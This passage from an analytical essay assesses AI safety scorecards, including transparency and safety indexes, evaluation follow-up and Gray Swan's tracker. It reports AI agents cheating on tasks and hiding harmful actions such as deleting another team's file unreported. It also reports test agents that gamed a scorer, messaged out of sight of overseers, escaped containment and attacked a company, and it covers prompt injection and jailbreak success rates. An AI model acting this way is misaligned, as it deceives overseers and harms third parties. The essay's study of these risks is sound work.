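| October 2023 | 10 | The team searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the team researched the other six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in scores in 2024 is the best evidence that AI developers respond to a scorecard. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so easier questions can't explain the rise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that every company in both the first and 2024 editions published new information, covering 16.6 indicators on average. Companies also set up internal procedures for preparing their answers. But some of the new information took very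 little effort to provide. For example, several companies explained that they did not use human labour to create their training data.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated the indicators and made several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got only 14 points each. Without the four newcomers, the 2025 average would rise to about 49. Some companies that had written their own reports in 2024, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not do so in 2025, which probably lowered their scores.

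Changes at individual companies are more informative. Meta submitted a report in 2025, but its score still fell from 60 to 31. OpenAI lost 14 points, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that sells mainly to businesses, rose from 25 to 66, but it stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had published the year before.

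Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about openness, with little sign of industry-wide pressure. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle of the rankings. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain nothing from an excellent one. If so, a scorecard may discourage the worst secrecy without making companies compete for the top score. Even that pressure has limits, since xAI and Midjourney apparently tolerated scores of 14 points.

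The index also shows that outsiders may learn little from a published safety result. Developers usually disclose that they tested their models for risks but often leave out the details needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't rule out contamination.

A transparency score measures what a company publishes, which may not reflect what it does. A developer gets no points for fixing a dangerous flaw without disclosing it, but could earn points by describing the flaw in detail and leaving it in place.

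### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade conduct as well as disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to assess companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades from the last two editions and the grades for three areas from the latest one. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations to prevent extreme catastrophes, such as losing control of a very powerful AI system.

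| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (score) | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
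| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | D- | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

Four companies got a worse overall grade than in the previous edition, and only Meta got a better one. Some of these changes may be tiny. On the usual American scale a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed keeping its C+ by 0.02 points. It got a C, the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower.

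Over a longer period, grades have improved somewhat. In the first index, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post. But the grades can't show that the index caused the improvement, and a company can raise its grade by disclosing more. When the winter edition came out, Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. The companies did respond in this case, but again by changing what they told people.

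The latest grades fit this pattern. Every company's grade for information sharing was at least as high as its overall grade. The panel may have graded that area more generously, but publishing a document is also much easier than changing how a company develops AI.

Axios reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or abandoned earlier promises to pause development. Yet these companies hold the top four places in the ranking. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, helped by xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. A ranking puts little pressure on the leaders if they all weaken their commitments together, because none of them loses its place.

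Customers should also be careful about using these grades to choose a product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model works in practice. Customers who rely on them could buy a faulty model from a company with good policies or pass over a suitable one from a company with a failing grade.

### Whether developers fix what testers find

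The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, tracks how developers responded to individual findings in 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers, of which 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. In 154 of those cases (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as changing the model or restricting access to it.

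This standard is demanding because the company also had to say it was responding to that finding. Some developers probably made repairs without announcing them. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Poor record-keeping makes this hard to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says system cards often give few details about outside testing, and that by some analyses the quality of this reporting has declined.

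Developers do react to serious incidents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The agents looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After a series of such incidents, Cotra writes, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Slowing training costs much more than filling in a survey, but the companies did it after actual failures. Ratings are meant to prompt a similar response before anyone is harmed.

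### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 safety tests and has reports on 78 models. Because it rates models instead of companies, it is closer to a crash-test programme than either of the older scorecards is.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

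OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. The four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over the best Gemini 4 model is weak evidence that it cheats less. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

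The models rank differently in a test of another hazard, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, such as a web page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. A company whose agents browse the web may therefore prefer a different model from one whose agents work only on internal files.

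Gray Swan keeps its test items private but lets anyone reuse its results, including the figures for each environment. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for one of its contests, in which people compete to break AI models. Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests in its tests, so a sponsor that received the attacks early could train its models to resist them.

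Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. OpenAI publicly mentioned Kolter's role at Gray Swan when Kolter joined its board in 2024. Nothing in the results suggests favouritism. OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test, but Google's came first in the test for hidden instructions.

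Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". It is only a few days old, and the models it rates came out before it did, so it can't yet have influenced any of them.

The effect of publishing scores will be hard to measure later because models were apparently already improving. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and both were on sale before Gray Swan published a score for either. If next year's models cheat less, the cause may be whatever was already reducing cheating, just as the end of a salmonella outbreak made Los Angeles' restaurant grades look effective. Gray Swan is working with Nvidia on 12 more tests. It could run them privately for several months before publishing any scores, which would at least show how fast models improve without publicity.

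### Who might put pressure on developers

Wan and colleagues expect their index to help clients, consumers, investors, journalists and policymakers demand more openness. The scores can't show whether it has helped, and the evidence is uneven across these groups.

**Consumers** could respond by choosing a safer chatbot. Erlei and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can use a simple accuracy label, but its participants weren't choosing between real products with different prices and abilities. The indexes don't track sales, so they can't show whether a good grade attracts customers as an IIHS award does. Researchers would also struggle to measure this effect as they did for cars. Duong and Scott could compare many car models with similar crash-test results but different awards, whereas the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. A customer who leaves xAI after it gets an F may also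 have left because a rival had just released a better model.

There is somewhat more evidence about business buyers. The three most open companies in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Corporate customers may ask harder questions than consumers do, such as whether a model's training data could get them sued. But Amazon also focuses on businesses and scored in the middle. The three leaders may also have less to lose by revealing how they train their models than companies competing to build the most capable models.

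Security gives business buyers a more direct interest in safety, because a firm whose agent obeys instructions hidden on a web page may lose its own data or money. Kahn reports that contestants in Gray Swan's first competition, in 2024, could usually get past even the best-protected models within about a day, and that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. This happened before the tracker existed, which suggests that developers will work on safety when failures hurt paying customers, even without a public score. Fear of bad publicity may also have played a part.

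**Insurers** could use safety scores to set premiums. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a year, and one in every thousand instances of cheating causes a loss of $100,000. If the agent cheats on 4% of tasks, the insurer should expect to pay $40,000 a year. If it cheats on 50%, the insurer should expect to pay $500,000. But real tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so an insurer would need records of actual losses before relying on the scores. It is unclear whether any insurer sets premiums this way.

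It is also unclear whether investors pay attention. In the study of mine-safety filings, investors reacted to information in financial reports even though it was already available elsewhere. Researchers could look for a similar reaction when a new AI Safety Index comes out, since Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Alibaba are all listed companies. A reaction would be hard to detect, because a change from D to D+ is minor compared with everything else that moves their share prices.

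Staff reactions may matter more. Johnson's study of workplace press releases suggested that employers improved safety largely because they worried about how their workers would react, and AI developers compete intensely for a small number of researchers. No comparable study has isolated the effect of AI safety grades on recruitment or resignations. The transparency index also involved staff, since its team spent months in 2024 discussing disclosure with employees at many of the companies. These discussions seem to have helped produce the new internal procedures. Preparing annual reports may have had a similar effect on water suppliers.

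Governments can use scores to write rules or to choose what they buy. The first transparency index influenced the disclosure requirements in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. But by the Belfer Center's count, policymakers took up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, and only one case led to binding action. A government could also refuse to buy from any developer with a failing grade, which would be simpler than passing a law. It is also unclear how far public purchasers take the existing scores into account.

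### When strangers bear the risk

Even if customers paid close attention to the scores, they might not care about the most important ones. People choosing a car or a restaurant bear much of the risk of a bad choice themselves, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, nearly all the victims will be people who never bought the model.

Suppose a flaw in a model causes an average of $100 of harm per customer each year, $5 to the customer and $95 to other people, and the developer could remove it for $30. Society would benefit from the repair. But a selfish customer who understood the rating perfectly would pay only $5 more for the safer model, so the developer would lose $25 by fixing it. A more accurate rating wouldn't change that. The developer would profit from the repair if courts made it pay for 27% of the harm to other people, because the extra $5 from the customer and about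 $26 in avoided damages would exceed the $30 spent.

The AI Safety Index is consistent with this objection. Seven of the nine companies did worse on existential safety than on current harms, and none did better. But current harms are also easier to deal with. Nobody has yet shown how to control an AI system much more capable than people, so low grades on existential safety may partly reflect the difficulty of the problem.

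Customer demand is not the only reason developers invest in safety. Gray Swan tested safeguards against biological misuse and found that a single jailbreak attempt had a 2.9% chance of working on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. An ordinary business gains almost nothing from these safeguards, but the developers built them anyway, whether from conviction, fear of regulation or concern for their reputations.

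A low attack success rate per attempt is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards within 24 tries. They aren't independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again, but Gray Swan found that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A regulator has reason to examine the results in this detail, unlike a customer choosing an office assistant.

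### Models without customers

Customers can't pressure a developer by refusing to buy a model that it uses only for its own work. METR argued in January 2025 that such a model can already be dangerous because thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that its developer never intended. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so customers couldn't have prevented it by choosing a different product.

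Gray Swan tests models as they are released, so its scores come too late to address the risks of a company using a model internally before release. The AI Safety Index is better suited to these risks because it grades the company, including its governance and its plans for dangerous capabilities. But its graders depend heavily on what companies disclose, and outsiders can rarely see how a company uses a model internally.

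Supporters of ratings can reply that customers are only one audience. Someone injured by a cheating agent could tell a court that the developer's agents cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs while a rival's cheated in 4%. The developer would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the problem or couldn't have avoided it. Investors could cite a company's grade when asking why it had dropped a safety commitment. Regulators could use the same grade to decide which developer to inspect first, and then ask for the internal evidence that the graders never saw.

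This is a good reply for released models, which anyone with access can test and score. For internal models, an evaluator first has to get access. A regulator that receives confidential summaries of their risks, as California's emergency office does, could publish a coarse grade without revealing the details. Employees can often see more than the regulator, and they don't need a rating to know that their own company is cutting corners. But they could use a grade to judge whether a competitor they might join does any better.
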